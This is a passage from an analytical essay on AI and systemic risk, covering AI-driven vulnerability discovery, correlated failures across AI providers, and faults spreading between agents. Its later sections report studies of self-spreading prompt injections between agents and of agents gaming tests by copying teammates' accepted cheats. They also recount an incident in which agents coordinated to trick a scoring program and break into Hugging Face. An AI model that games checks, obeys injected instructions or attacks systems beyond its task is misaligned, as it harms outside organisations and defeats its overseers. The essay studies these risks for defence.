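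Searching for flaws first helps only if someone can fix them. More than 100 people contributed to Firefox's security work in April, according to VPNCentral's *Mozilla Fixed 423 Firefox Security Bugs in April*, but Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) notes that many open-source projects have far smaller teams. Anthropic has been reporting flaws to such projects alongside Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations early use of Mythos Preview. As of 22 May, it had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of patches for 97 of the flaws (6%), according to company figures quoted in Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). Some of the people who maintain these projects asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly, according to a passage reproduced on longform.social.

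Five months into the programme, VulnCheck (2026) counted 26,153 findings and only 202 repairs. These totals make the repair rate look worse than it was, because Anthropic had reported fewer than a tenth of the findings. Of the roughly 2,300 that it had reported and not withdrawn, about 9% had a confirmed repair, which was only slightly better than in May.

Small organisations benefit when someone else repairs their software. A clinic with no security staff gets all 271 of Mozilla's repairs by restarting Firefox, but it gets no comparable repairs for a scanner whose maker has gone out of business.

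If attackers were gaining more from AI than defenders, successful attacks should have soared. Saxe argues in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* that no such surge had appeared, which suggests that a shortage of unknown flaws was never what held attackers back. The figures are less clear. In *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, Hinton (2026) reports an analysis by Talos, Cisco's security research unit. Published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of flaws that attackers have used rose 37%. On those figures, attackers use a shrinking share of flaws. But Cornelißen notes that VulnCheck puts the share steady at about 1.4%, which would mean that the number of flaws in use had roughly doubled. The number has risen on either count, which weakens Saxe's case. The AI-run break-ins at 395 organisations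 in late August also count against it, although they were a single campaign and not a general surge.

### A limited stock of old flaws

Steinhauer told Forlini that the discovery and repair of flaws should follow a bell curve, declining after a peak as companies fix the underlying problems in their software. He compares the disruption to closing a bridge to mend a crack, which is a nuisance but much better than letting it collapse. Mozilla likewise says that "the defects are finite". Dontje (2026) writes in *There's only so much code* that Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code.

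The argument that AI helps to repair old flaws depends on how quickly programmers add new ones. Suppose a program has 1,000 old flaws. Each AI search finds half of the flaws in the program, and programmers repair those but add 50 new ones before the next search. The searches find 500 flaws, then 275, then about 163. The surge ends as the number settles at 50 per search, the rate at which programmers add flaws. If they add 200 between searches, the searches find 500, then 350, then 275, and the number settles at 200. A better search tool does not change the final number, but it leaves fewer flaws in the program between searches.

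Much therefore depends on whether AI-written code adds flaws faster than people used to. Because AI lets programmers produce much more code, the number of new flaws can rise even if each line is as safe as before. Mozilla concedes in a footnote that AI-assisted programs could become too complex for people to understand, and that their flaws might grow more complex at least as fast as AI gets better at finding them. But *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that developers can run the same AI search before they release a program, so that new code starts out largely free of flaws. That seems realistic for a large software company, but less so for the programs Schneier describes in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, which AI writes on demand and users soon delete. Schneier is more hopeful, partly because code that follows standard practices is easier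 for both AI and engineers to check.

Each better model may also show that there are more old flaws than previously thought, as Mythos Preview did when it found 271 in Firefox, which Opus 4.6 had already searched. In *Cybersecurity after Mythos*, mtslive is more optimistic, because advanced models found a single old flaw in some of the software that fuzzers had tested most heavily, compared with hundreds in Firefox. This suggests that flaws get harder to find once the easy ones are fixed. The best test would be to run a new model on code that an earlier model has already helped to clean, and count the flaws it finds.

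The decline in flaws that Steinhauer hopes for has not clearly appeared yet. By Talos's count, Microsoft published about 100 flaws a month before June, 975 in September and 1,415 in October. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Patches Record 1,329 Security Flaws as Hackers Actively Exploit Two* (2026) calls December's 1,329 a record, so it must count differently from Talos. Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026) reported that in August the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, was approaching 2,000 recorded flaws per release. These totals do not refute the finite-stock argument, because AI search keeps reaching new programs, and the overall count can rise while the count for each program falls.

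### A dangerous transition

Schneier accepts much of both cases. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), he says that defence will win "eventually, probably", but that "a few years of constant hacks" may come first. He expects phones, browsers and major internet services to do well because their makers can update them quickly, and cars, electrical transformers and old banking and airline systems to do worse. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), a comment on Mozilla's results, he says that AI favours defenders if they can write patches and get them to users quickly.

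A transition can last much longer than the surge of flaws behind it. Suppose a hospital can safely test and install 200 patches a month. If 500 arrive every month for half a year, the hospital falls 1,800 behind. If the flow then drops to 50 a month, it needs another full year to catch up. Managers could shorten that year by skipping tests, at the price of more outages. (The figures are invented, and a sensible hospital would install the most urgent patches first.)

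Anthropic takes a similar position. When it launched Project Glasswing, it warned that the consequences could be severe once such abilities spread, and offered defenders early access as part of the answer. In its report on Mythos Preview, quoted by Simmons in *AI & Security*, the company acknowledges that attackers could gain more in the short term if laboratories release such models carelessly. By May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, and that the main limit was now how fast people could verify, disclose and patch them.

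Anthropic has an obvious interest in this view because it sells the models. If they are both dangerous and indispensable to defenders, that helps its sales and justifies its control over who gets them first. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complains that Anthropic withholds details outsiders would need to check its results. Still, the low number of repairs is awkward for Anthropic to publish, and Kapoor and Narayanan, who have no model to sell, also expect a rough transition.

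### Where the two cases part

Both sides can accept that large failures are not new, that AI is finding a great many flaws and that hospitals are poorly defended. They disagree on four questions that evidence could settle.

- Do AI systems fail together? Narayanan and Kapoor suggest using simpler, more reliable AI systems to oversee more capable ones. If each of two systems misses 1% of errors, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same error once in 10,000 times. If both rely on the same model and always miss the same errors, the second system adds nothing and the figure stays at once in 100.
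- Do faults spread from one AI system to another? An agent with few permissions and a working circuit breaker should do little damage outside its own task. If other agents act on its output without checking it, a mistake could reach several organisations before anyone notices.
- Does repair keep pace with attack? Firefox shows that it can when a well-staffed company controls both the code and the updates. The dispute is mainly about small open-source projects, and about hospitals and public offices that have to test each patch before they install it.
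- Can services absorb a failure? A hospital that regularly practises working on paper may get through a three-day outage with delays and cancelled appointments. If its staff have never worked without the computers, patients may come to harm within hours, whether the outage began with an AI agent, a criminal or a faulty update.

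## Whether AI systems fail at the same time

A county's hospital, ambulance service and council might buy AI tools from three different companies. The hospital's tool drafts notes, the ambulance service's sorts emergency calls, and the council's answers questions about benefits. If all three tools are built on the same language model, one fault in that model could stop or mislead all three services at the same time, even if each buyer believed its purchase affected nobody else.

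### How separate organisations come to share a failure

AI systems might share more than a model. Tools with different models may run in the same cloud region (a group of neighbouring data centres) or check passwords through the same login service. Rival companies may have trained their models on much the same text, and the models may have picked up the same mistakes from it. Ordinary office software can also be a shared point of failure, as Microsoft 365 was when it went down in November.

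Finance has at least a rough measure of how much firms rely on the same AI providers. According to *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026), three providers supply 44% of the outside AI models that UK financial firms use. That figure does not measure how much losing those models would harm the firms, since a bank may use one to draft emails and another to approve payments.

A shared fault can cause an outage or make several systems give the same wrong answer, and the two need different defences. Staff notice an outage within minutes and can switch to their downtime procedure, but a tool that gives wrong answers seems to work normally, so the errors may continue for weeks. A second provider in another region protects a hospital against outages, but not against the same wrong answers if it runs the same model.

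*The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) points out that a firm can use an AI system that is accurate, fair and well supervised, and still have no rehearsed way to carry on if its only provider fails. *The Innovation Tax* (2026) uses the term "algorithmic coupling" for a different risk, that two banks make similar decisions because they use similar AI, even if neither owes the other money. In its formula, the extra correlation between the banks depends on how much each uses AI and how far their vendors overlap, and it falls to zero if they share no vendor. That seems too optimistic, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

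### What correlation does to a backup

A hospital that worries about losing its AI provider can pay for a second one. Say that each provider is down 1% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both are down only 0.01% of the time. To allow for shared causes, we need their correlation, ρ (the Greek letter rho), which is 0 when the failures are unrelated and 1 when the two providers always fail together. If each fails with probability p, the chance that both are down is

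p² + ρp(1 − p)

The term p² is the chance of a coincidence, and the rest comes from whatever the providers share. The formula follows from the definition of correlation. The two cannot both be down more often than either one is, so the joint probability can exceed p² by at most p − p², which equals p(1 − p), and ρ is the fraction of that maximum that actually occurs. At p = 1% it gives these results:

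| Correlation ρ | Both down | Hours a year with neither | Chance that the backup is down when the main provider fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.9 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 10 | 11% |
| 0.3 | 0.31% | 27 | 31% |
| 1 | 1% | 88 | 100% |

At a fairly modest correlation of ρ = 0.3, the hospital loses both providers at once 31 times as often as it would if their failures were unrelated. The backup is still worth having because it prevents about 69% of the lost hours, but a manager who treated the failures as unrelated and multiplied 1% by 1% would expect it to prevent 99%.

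Correlation also makes the usual ways of improving a backup less effective. Halving each provider's failure rate would cut joint failures to a quarter if the providers failed independently, but only to about half at ρ = 0.3. Adding a third provider might barely help. If all the correlation comes from one login service that every provider uses, that service alone makes them all fail about 0.302% of the time. A third provider using the same service would lower the joint failure rate only from 0.307% to 0.302%, so the hospital would do better to find one with a different login service.

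Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, reach a similar conclusion about AI agents that share a model. Both work for the US Federal Reserve, but the views are their own. They show mathematically that adding more agents cannot reduce the expected loss in the worst cases below a certain level, and they conclude that regulators should limit dependence on any single model in advance. Their numbers are illustrative, and they leave fitting the theory to real data as an open problem.

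The hospital would also find it hard to estimate ρ from experience. If failures last a day, the 0.31% in the table amounts to about 1.1 days a year with neither provider working. But about one year in three would have no such day, and the hospital might wrongly conclude that its backup was independent.

### When AI providers go down

Whether AI systems from different providers fail at the same time depends on the cause of the outage. On 10 June 2025, a routine operating-system update cut many of OpenAI's servers off from their network. ChatGPT and other companies' products that use OpenAI's models had errors for much of the day. The fault was confined to OpenAI, so a backup from another provider should have worked.

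Two days later, Google's cloud service failed. OpenAI's models kept running, but some customers could not log in because their login methods depended on outside companies.

On 18 November 2025, an outage at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, kept many people from reaching either ChatGPT or Claude for about three hours. Nothing was wrong with either model. Cloudflare had changed the permissions on a database, which doubled the size of a file its software used to recognise bots, and the software crashed when it loaded the file. An office that used one model through its website and kept the other as a backup could have lost both.

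A backup can also fail because the main provider's customers all switch to it during an outage. That would be a cascade, and it could happen even if the two companies shared nothing. On 4 June 2024, Claude and the AI search service Perplexity had trouble within hours of a ChatGPT outage, and some journalists suggested that ChatGPT's users had overloaded them. The timing is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it.

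When an AI provider fails, whether its rivals can handle the extra load depends mostly on how many users switch. Suppose the failed provider handled half of all requests, and two rivals each handled a quarter while running at 70% of capacity. If a third of the failed provider's users switch, the rivals' load rises to about 93% of capacity, which they can manage. If all of them switch, it rises to 140%. People who switch by hand do so gradually, and many don't bother, but software that switches automatically could move everyone within seconds.

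Even if a backup model can handle the extra traffic after an outage, moving many users to it can create a risk that they all get the same wrong answers. In *Contingent Exposure Routing for Financial AI*, Gupta (2026) considers financial institutions spread evenly across several models. Each model's errors affect every institution that uses it, and so affect prices. If the models' errors are independent, the expected squared error in prices is proportional to the sum of the squares of the models' shares of users. With eight models, that sum is 0.125. If four fail and their users spread evenly over the other four, it doubles to 0.25. If the displaced users all move to just one of the remaining models, it reaches 0.44. The institutions' monitoring may still show that every request succeeded.

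Spreading users across models helps only with errors that the models do not share. Gupta recorded 1,024 answers from four OpenAI models to calculations about how much of an asset to buy or sell. Assigning institutions to models based on their holdings reduced the risk by 3.3% compared with only balancing the number of institutions on each model. The four models were old and came from one company, so a mix of vendors might do better. Gupta presents the method as a stress test and does not estimate how likely a crash is.

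### The theory of monoculture

In farming, a monoculture is a single crop grown everywhere, which one disease can ruin. The comparison with software suggests that a shared algorithm can do harm when something unusual happens, and Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that it can also do harm in normal times.

In one model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same list of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates with either its own recruiter or an algorithm that both can buy, and the algorithm is more accurate than either recruiter. The firms then choose in a random order. If both use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second has to take the algorithm's second choice. If both use recruiters, the firm that chooses second often still gets its own recruiter's favourite, because the two recruiters make different mistakes.

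Kleinberg and Raghavan assume conditions under which the top choice from a new ranking is better on average than the second choice from one already used. They show that there is always some level of accuracy, higher than the recruiters', at which each firm does better by using the algorithm whatever the other does, but the two firms together hire worse candidates than if both had kept their recruiters. A sufficiently accurate algorithm avoids this problem, since two firms using a perfect ranking would hire the two best candidates.

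Raghavan has since argued that people worry too much about monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) respond to the common fear that a shared algorithm will shut some people out of every job. They argue that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whether firms use one algorithm or many. They accept that several algorithms together contain more information than one, but note that a single system could combine them all, if that is practical. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models.

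These reassurances don't apply well to hospitals, because any number of hospitals can make a mistake on the same day. For example, forty hospitals might use dosing tools that each have a 1% chance of giving dangerous advice on any given day. If they all share one tool, all forty get dangerous advice on one day in a hundred. If they use forty unrelated tools, five or more get dangerous advice on the same day only about once in 20,000 days. An average of 0.4 hospitals a day are affected in both cases, but intensive care units can treat a few poisoned patients every week more easily than a whole region's at once.

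A shared tool, however, needs only one repair, and an error repeated in forty hospitals should be easier to spot than forty unrelated ones. Hedden and Raghavan similarly think discrimination may be easier to detect when one algorithm makes every decision. Sharing a tool therefore looks best where mistakes are easy to reverse and someone is checking for them.

### How often models give the same wrong answer

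Using different models is a defence only if they make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using three datasets. Two came from public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests. One covered 349 models answering 12,032 questions, and the other covered 71 models answering 14,042. For the third, the researchers had 20 models rate how well applicants suited jobs, using 1,800 pairs of CVs and job descriptions.

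Accurate models often agree because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at test questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On the larger leaderboard, the pairs chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the smaller one, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% at random. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same wrong answer to more than 99.8% of the questions they both missed, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

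These comparisons probably make the models look a little more alike than they are. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even two people working independently would choose the same wrong answer more often than chance. If the answer key has a mistake, models that all found the right answer would be counted as making the same error. Neither effect seems likely to account for all the agreement beyond chance, and neither explains why Kim and colleagues found more agreement between models from the same company.

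The agreement rate measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, while ρ measures whether they tend to be wrong on the same questions. A hospital that uses one model to check another needs both numbers, because the check misses an error only when both models give the same wrong answer. With the earlier p = 1% and ρ = 0.3, both models are wrong on 0.31% of questions. If they agree on 60% of those, wrong answers pass the check on about 0.18% of all questions. For independent models that chose among three wrong answers at random, the figure would be 0.003%.

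Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different companies. Better models can still make users safer overall, even if a second model becomes less useful as a backup. Suppose that a new generation cuts each model's error rate from 10% to 2% while ρ rises from 0.3 to 0.6. The two models are then wrong together on 1.2% of questions, down from 3.7%. However, the second model, which used to catch at least 63% of the first one's errors, might now catch only 39% if the two always chose the same wrong answer.

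When different AI models rank people similarly, the same applicants can be rejected everywhere. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. When each firm picked a language model at random to rank them, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms' rankings were unrelated, only about 0.3% would get none.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate experiment in which seven models were given the same 64 trading scenarios. The researchers set aside the part of each decision that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then compared the rest. Pairs of more capable models behaved more alike. Averaging the decisions of any number of such models would remove only about half of the variation in a single model's decisions, because the models share the other half.

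Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference, unlike in the study by Kim and colleagues. Seven models make only 21 pairs, so the analysis could easily have missed a small effect. Both studies indicate that choosing another vendor does not reliably give a different answer.

Ross and colleagues then put AI traders into a simulated market. When the information was accurate, adding more of them kept the price closer to the true value, so acting alike helped. In another version, every trader received eight comments each round claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high. The average pricing error in a market made up entirely of AI traders was then five to seven times the error in a market with no AI traders. The comments also told the traders to use the lower figure, so the experiment tested their trust in a bad source as much as their similarity.

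In simulations described in Digital Watch's *European Central Bank examines systemic risks linked to AI-driven finance*, agents based on language models coordinated less than agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), which suggests they may be less likely to fail together. They were also less predictable. However, different models can fail together without sharing a flaw. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) describes bank-run experiments in which agents from several model families withdrew their money to protect themselves, causing the bank to fail. A greater variety of models might not have prevented this, because each withdrawal made sense on its own.

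### A simulated attack on the banks' AI suppliers

The Bank of England has begun to test these possibilities. In April, Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that the Bank was running scenarios and simulations focused on herding. By November, the Bank was warning that autonomous AI could amplify market swings, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

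*Cyber-Financial Contagion* (Leytes, 2026) simulates a complete cascade, from an attack on one AI vendor to the failure of banks. Leytes works for NICE Actimize, which sells fraud-detection software to banks. The simulated system has 60 AI vendors and 220 banks, with 2,476 links between vendors and banks and 1,400 loans or other exposures between banks. As in much of the technology industry, a few vendors have most of the customers, and the largest serves 194 of the banks.

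Each run begins with an attacker compromising a vendor. The compromise can spread to any other vendor that serves one of the same banks, and each vendor stays compromised until it recovers. Banks that rely on compromised vendors work less and less well. A badly impaired bank passes losses to the banks exposed to it, and a bank fails when its losses use up too much of its capital.

| Vendors attacked at the start | Most banks impaired at once, on average |
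|---|---|
| The most critical vendors, one at a time | 128 |
| A vendor of middling importance | 71 |
| A minor vendor | 12 |
| Ten minor vendors together | About 27 |
| Two of the most critical vendors together | 187 |

An attack on one of the most critical vendors led to about eight bank failures on average, while an attack on a minor vendor led to none. Leytes concludes that the danger comes from customers being concentrated in a few vendors rather than from the number of vendors. Comparing one big vendor with ten small ones is suggestive but not quite fair, because the small vendors also have fewer customers. A better test would split the big vendor's customers among ten small ones and repeat the attack.

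Much of the damage also comes from an assumption about how the compromise spreads. At each step, a compromised vendor has a 10% chance of infecting each vendor it shares a bank with. Vendors share banks with about 41 others on average and take between five and six steps to recover, so each one would infect about 23 more. In the branching model, this means R starts at about 23, and the infection spreads until it runs short of vendors to infect. When the attack begins with a top vendor, 43 of the 60 vendors are compromised at the peak. The 128 impaired banks therefore reflect the failure of most vendors, not just one popular vendor. An attacker might well get from one vendor to another through a shared customer, but the simulation provides no evidence that this would happen so easily.

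The harm from an attack also depends on what else is happening at the time. Danielsson's 2026 lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a cyberattack on a calm day is usually a costly nuisance, while the same attack on 16 March 2020, when investors were rushing for cash because of Covid, could have made a crisis worse. Leytes's model leaves out such conditions, so it may understate the danger in this respect.

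Leytes warns against reading any of the numbers as a forecast for a real institution. The vendors, banks and loans are all synthetic, and the cascade happens because the simulation's rules allow it. The simulation can show which assumptions would make a large cascade possible, and that slower repairs make it worse, but it is not based on a real incident with logs that an investigator could check. It would be better evidence if someone ran it with the real customer list of an AI vendor that had already failed and compared the banks it predicted would get into trouble with those that did.

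## Whether faults spread from one AI agent to another

A failure in one AI system can spread to another that shares no model or supplier with it, if the second acts on what the first has written. That would be a cascade rather than a common-mode failure, in which systems fail from a shared cause. Hospital programs have exchanged data for decades, but mostly in fixed formats. AI agents also read free text, such as emails and notes, and can act on almost anything in it.

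Three kinds of fault can pass between agents. A wrong result spreads when one agent records a mistake and others treat it as fact. A malicious instruction spreads when someone hides a command in an email or web page and an agent that reads it obeys. A habit spreads when an agent sees how another got its work accepted and does the same. These faults need different defences, because checking facts can catch a wrong result but would miss a hidden command to forward a patient's file, or an agent that has learned to skip a safety test but usually gets the right answer.

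### A wrong weight in a chain of three agents

Suppose a children's ward uses three agents in a row. An intake agent copies the admission form into the record, a dosing agent calculates doses, and an ordering agent orders the medicine. A six-year-old's form gives her weight as 44 pounds (20 kilograms), but the intake agent records 44 kilograms. The dosing agent allows 15 milligrams of paracetamol per kilogram, so it prescribes 660 milligrams instead of 300. The ordering agent checks the dose against the recorded weight, finds that it matches, and places the order. A few days of such doses could damage her liver.

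The ordering agent's check failed because it relied on the wrong figure. Comparing the new weight with the one from her last visit would have stopped the error at the intake agent. A table of normal weights by age would have stopped it at the dosing agent, and a pharmacist who noticed the patient's age could still have refused the order. The earliest check is the most useful because any other program can use the wrong weight once it is in the record. Xing and Lin warn that a small misreading early in a long task can grow this way without the user noticing.

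A shared library can spread a fault faster than a chain of agents can. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes an experiment in which agents had to prove mathematical statements. One agent found a way to make the checking program accept a false proof. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a library, so agents that looked there for good techniques found fakes. According to tbreak, the agents had genuinely solved 37 problems by then, and they got fake proofs accepted for the remaining 34 in 27 minutes. The library spread both the false results and the practice of producing them, and the only automatic check had already failed.

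### Instructions that copy themselves

A malicious prompt is much more dangerous if it includes an instruction to pass it on to other agents. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson traces research on these self-perpetuating prompts back to at least 2024, when Lee and Tiwari studied them. Some early demonstrations relied on a shared memory that stored incoming text word for word, so no agent had to choose to repeat it.

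In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would spread such messages by choice. They had an AI model rewrite the messages repeatedly and kept the versions that spread best. Some messages promoted an idea, such as a love of whales or the supremacy of AI. Others were requests for actions, from saving an advertisement to deleting a user's files.

In one experiment, six agents worked on a shared software project, and one of them had instructions to spread a belief. The others often adopted the belief when that agent could message all of them, but it seldom spread further when the agent could message only one and had to rely on it to persuade the rest. Harmful beliefs spread less well than harmless ones, and some models never adopted them.

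A second experiment imitated a large, loose network. Agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost all memory of the conversation except what they had saved in files. When the message asked for an action, the starting agent infected 61% of the agents it met. Whether infected agents then passed the message on depended on where they had saved it. In 88% of later attempts, the message was in a file that the agent's software loaded at the start of every session, and 55% of those attempts succeeded. The rate fell to 17% when the message was in some other file, mostly because the agent never brought it up.

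Together these figures give an average success rate of about 50%. In the branching model, R is then half the number of agents each infected agent meets, so the message keeps spreading if each one meets more than two others. If half of the agents were immune, each would have to meet more than four. Busy office agents could easily exceed either number, so protection has to come mainly from lowering the success rate.

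When Papadopoulos and colleagues added a paragraph to the agents' instructions warning about self-spreading ideas, infection fell almost to zero. It stayed there even when the researchers bred new messages to get around the warning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune without the warning, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so more capable models are not always safer. Agents with a task to do often failed to pass the message on.

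Beliefs also changed as agents put them into their own words. After passing through several agents, a message about the dominance of American technology had become a note about the type of computer the agents ran on. Messages with instructions to copy them exactly lasted better. But the same methods failed on a simulated social network, where agents were more suspicious and other posts diluted the message. Papadopoulos and colleagues also searched Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, and found several attempts at self-spreading messages, but none was very successful. Someone attacking a hospital would probably do better with a compromised coding tool, which doesn't have to persuade anyone.

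### The spread of cheating in Vaid's experiments

A habit can spread between agents even if nobody intends it to. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied agents that cheat on a task to pass an automated check. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments, fixing the design and analysis of each in writing beforehand. The experiments covered six commercial models and 20,111 agents, but that total counts an agent again in each round, and the number of separate agents is closer to 12,000.

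Each agent received a programming problem with a mistake in one of its tests, so correct code would always fail. Its instructions were not to write code to suit particular tests, and to stop and explain if it could not finish the task. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed, or report the faulty test. It cheated if it made the test pass, for example by returning the test's wrong answer. In most experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which usually showed whether the system had accepted each submission.

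These are the main results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used by about 80% of the agents. They come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
| An empty team record | 33% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
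| An accepted cheat, and a teammate's warning | 82% |
| A cheat with no label, and a teammate's warning | 20% |

The 33% in the second row shows that agents can start cheating without an example. Vaid traced this cheating to one sentence in the team instructions, which said the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams without it.

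The 94% figure comes from live teams, where only 4% of agents cheated when the record contained only honest work. That contrast exaggerates the effect of seeing a cheat, because teams that had been honest so far were probably working on less tempting problems. In a fairer test, Vaid wrote the records and varied only the number of accepted cheats. With one accepted cheat in the record instead of none, Luna's rate of cheating rose from 44% to 96%. GPT-5.6 Terra's rate went from 17% to 58%, while the older GPT-4.1 jumped from 9% to 86%.

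Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents were always honest. On one problem, when the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one.

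This is weaker evidence of copying than it looks. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, but the 11% of unplanted agents that cheated early amounts to about 21 of the 191 in a network, so most of them probably had another reason to cheat. Seeing honest teammates fail is a likely one, since 14% of agents in a separate experiment by Vaid cheated after seeing six do so. Cheating also depended on the problem. On a second problem, all 3,055 submissions followed the rule despite the planted cheater. Nearly all the agents with a cheating neighbour were therefore working on the problem where cheating was common anyway, so the gap between 44% and 2% overstates the effect of a neighbour. Cheating reached 34% of agents in networks with random links and 26% in those with tight clusters, but 12 networks are too few to show that the shape caused the difference.

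### What the design can show

The experiments with planted records are good evidence that a teammate's accepted cheat makes some models much more likely to cheat. Vaid kept the models and the rule the same and changed one feature of the record at a time, so the change in the record must explain the change in behaviour. The reason for the effect is less clear. Agents often wrote that earlier acceptance made the method permissible, and changing the label on an identical cheat changed how often they copied it. But agents had no honest way to pass in these experiments, and most copied a cheat even when the record labelled it rejected, which suggests that they copied it partly just because the code passed.

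In most real work, unlike in these experiments, an honest agent can usually succeed. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the study can't show how often cheating would start in a working system or how far it would spread in a hospital. The habit also mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. These fresh agents cheated on a new problem 39% of the time, compared with 70% for agents that had seen an accepted cheat and stayed in the same conversation, and 32% for agents that had not seen one.

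The choice of model might matter more than any of this. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so buyers should not assume one company's agents are always safer.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which evaluates AI models, published the fullest account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI had been testing how well tens of thousands of agents could attack software. The test's designers estimated that 30–40% of the targets were impossible to attack in the permitted way. The agents were supposed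 to be isolated from one another, but they shared a server that supplied software, and some discovered that they could leave messages on it.

An agent with an impossible task posted a request for help on 8 July, and within a few hours more than 50 agents were using the message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Most aimed to learn how the test was scored so they could trick the scoring program.

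Discoveries almost certainly spread from agent to agent. One agent found a way into Hugging Face, another repeated it and posted the details, and hundreds then changed what they were doing. METR's investigators could follow these steps in the agents' messages and written reasoning, and they judged that the group achieved things a single agent probably could not have. This meets both conditions for treating AI as a cause. The agents' heavy use of the software server had already caused an outage inside OpenAI on 4 July.

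It is harder to say whether the willingness to attack also spread. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined it. One noted that the attack was outside its task but continued, citing the impossibility of the task and "peers doing it". Some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test to gather information for the others. But Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat, so those that found it may have needed little persuasion.

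Similar agents in the same situation can also reach the same bad idea separately. About 95% of the attackers ran on a single research model. OpenAI replaced the server on 6 July, erasing an earlier set of messages, but new agents were leaving messages again two days later. The agent that started the main board did not know that others had started one five hours earlier. This looks more like a common-mode failure than a habit passing from agent to agent. To tell the two apart, someone would have to run the same agents on the same tasks without a message board and count how many attacked an outside company.

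The incident shows that a fault among one company's agents can harm another organisation. METR describes no agent outside OpenAI, at Hugging Face or elsewhere, that took up the attack, so the incident does not show a fault spreading between different organisations' agents. Such spread would need a channel that agents with different owners can all read. Anderson describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs. Public websites could therefore provide the channel, although these agents also shared a model and a tester.

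The attack ended after many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. Anderson adds that the company had deliberately turned off monitoring for these tests.

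METR's account also has limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covers and supplied the records. The investigators had six days to study about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied on AI agents to read most of them, and those agents made mistakes. METR's count of the participants is more reliable than any breakdown of their motives.

### When agents correct one another

Connected agents can also stop a fault from spreading. In the study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, agents with the warning often persuaded infected agents to delete the message, so immunity spread too. In one of Vaid's experiments, a cheater's unlabelled code led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. That number fell to 12 with one warning from an honest teammate and to 2 with two warnings. In the large networks, the cheating rate was 12% with warnings and 30% without them.

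Even the agents attacking Hugging Face corrected some of one another's mistakes. When one agent predicted that their computers would soon restart, others quickly showed that the prediction was wrong. But a later false prediction of a restart led some agents to rush their plans. The whole group also believed that the scoring program would check their transcripts for signs of cheating. OpenAI had not set it up to do this, so a cheat they found within hours would have earned full marks. The agents seem to have been better at correcting claims they could soon test than claims about a process they could not see.

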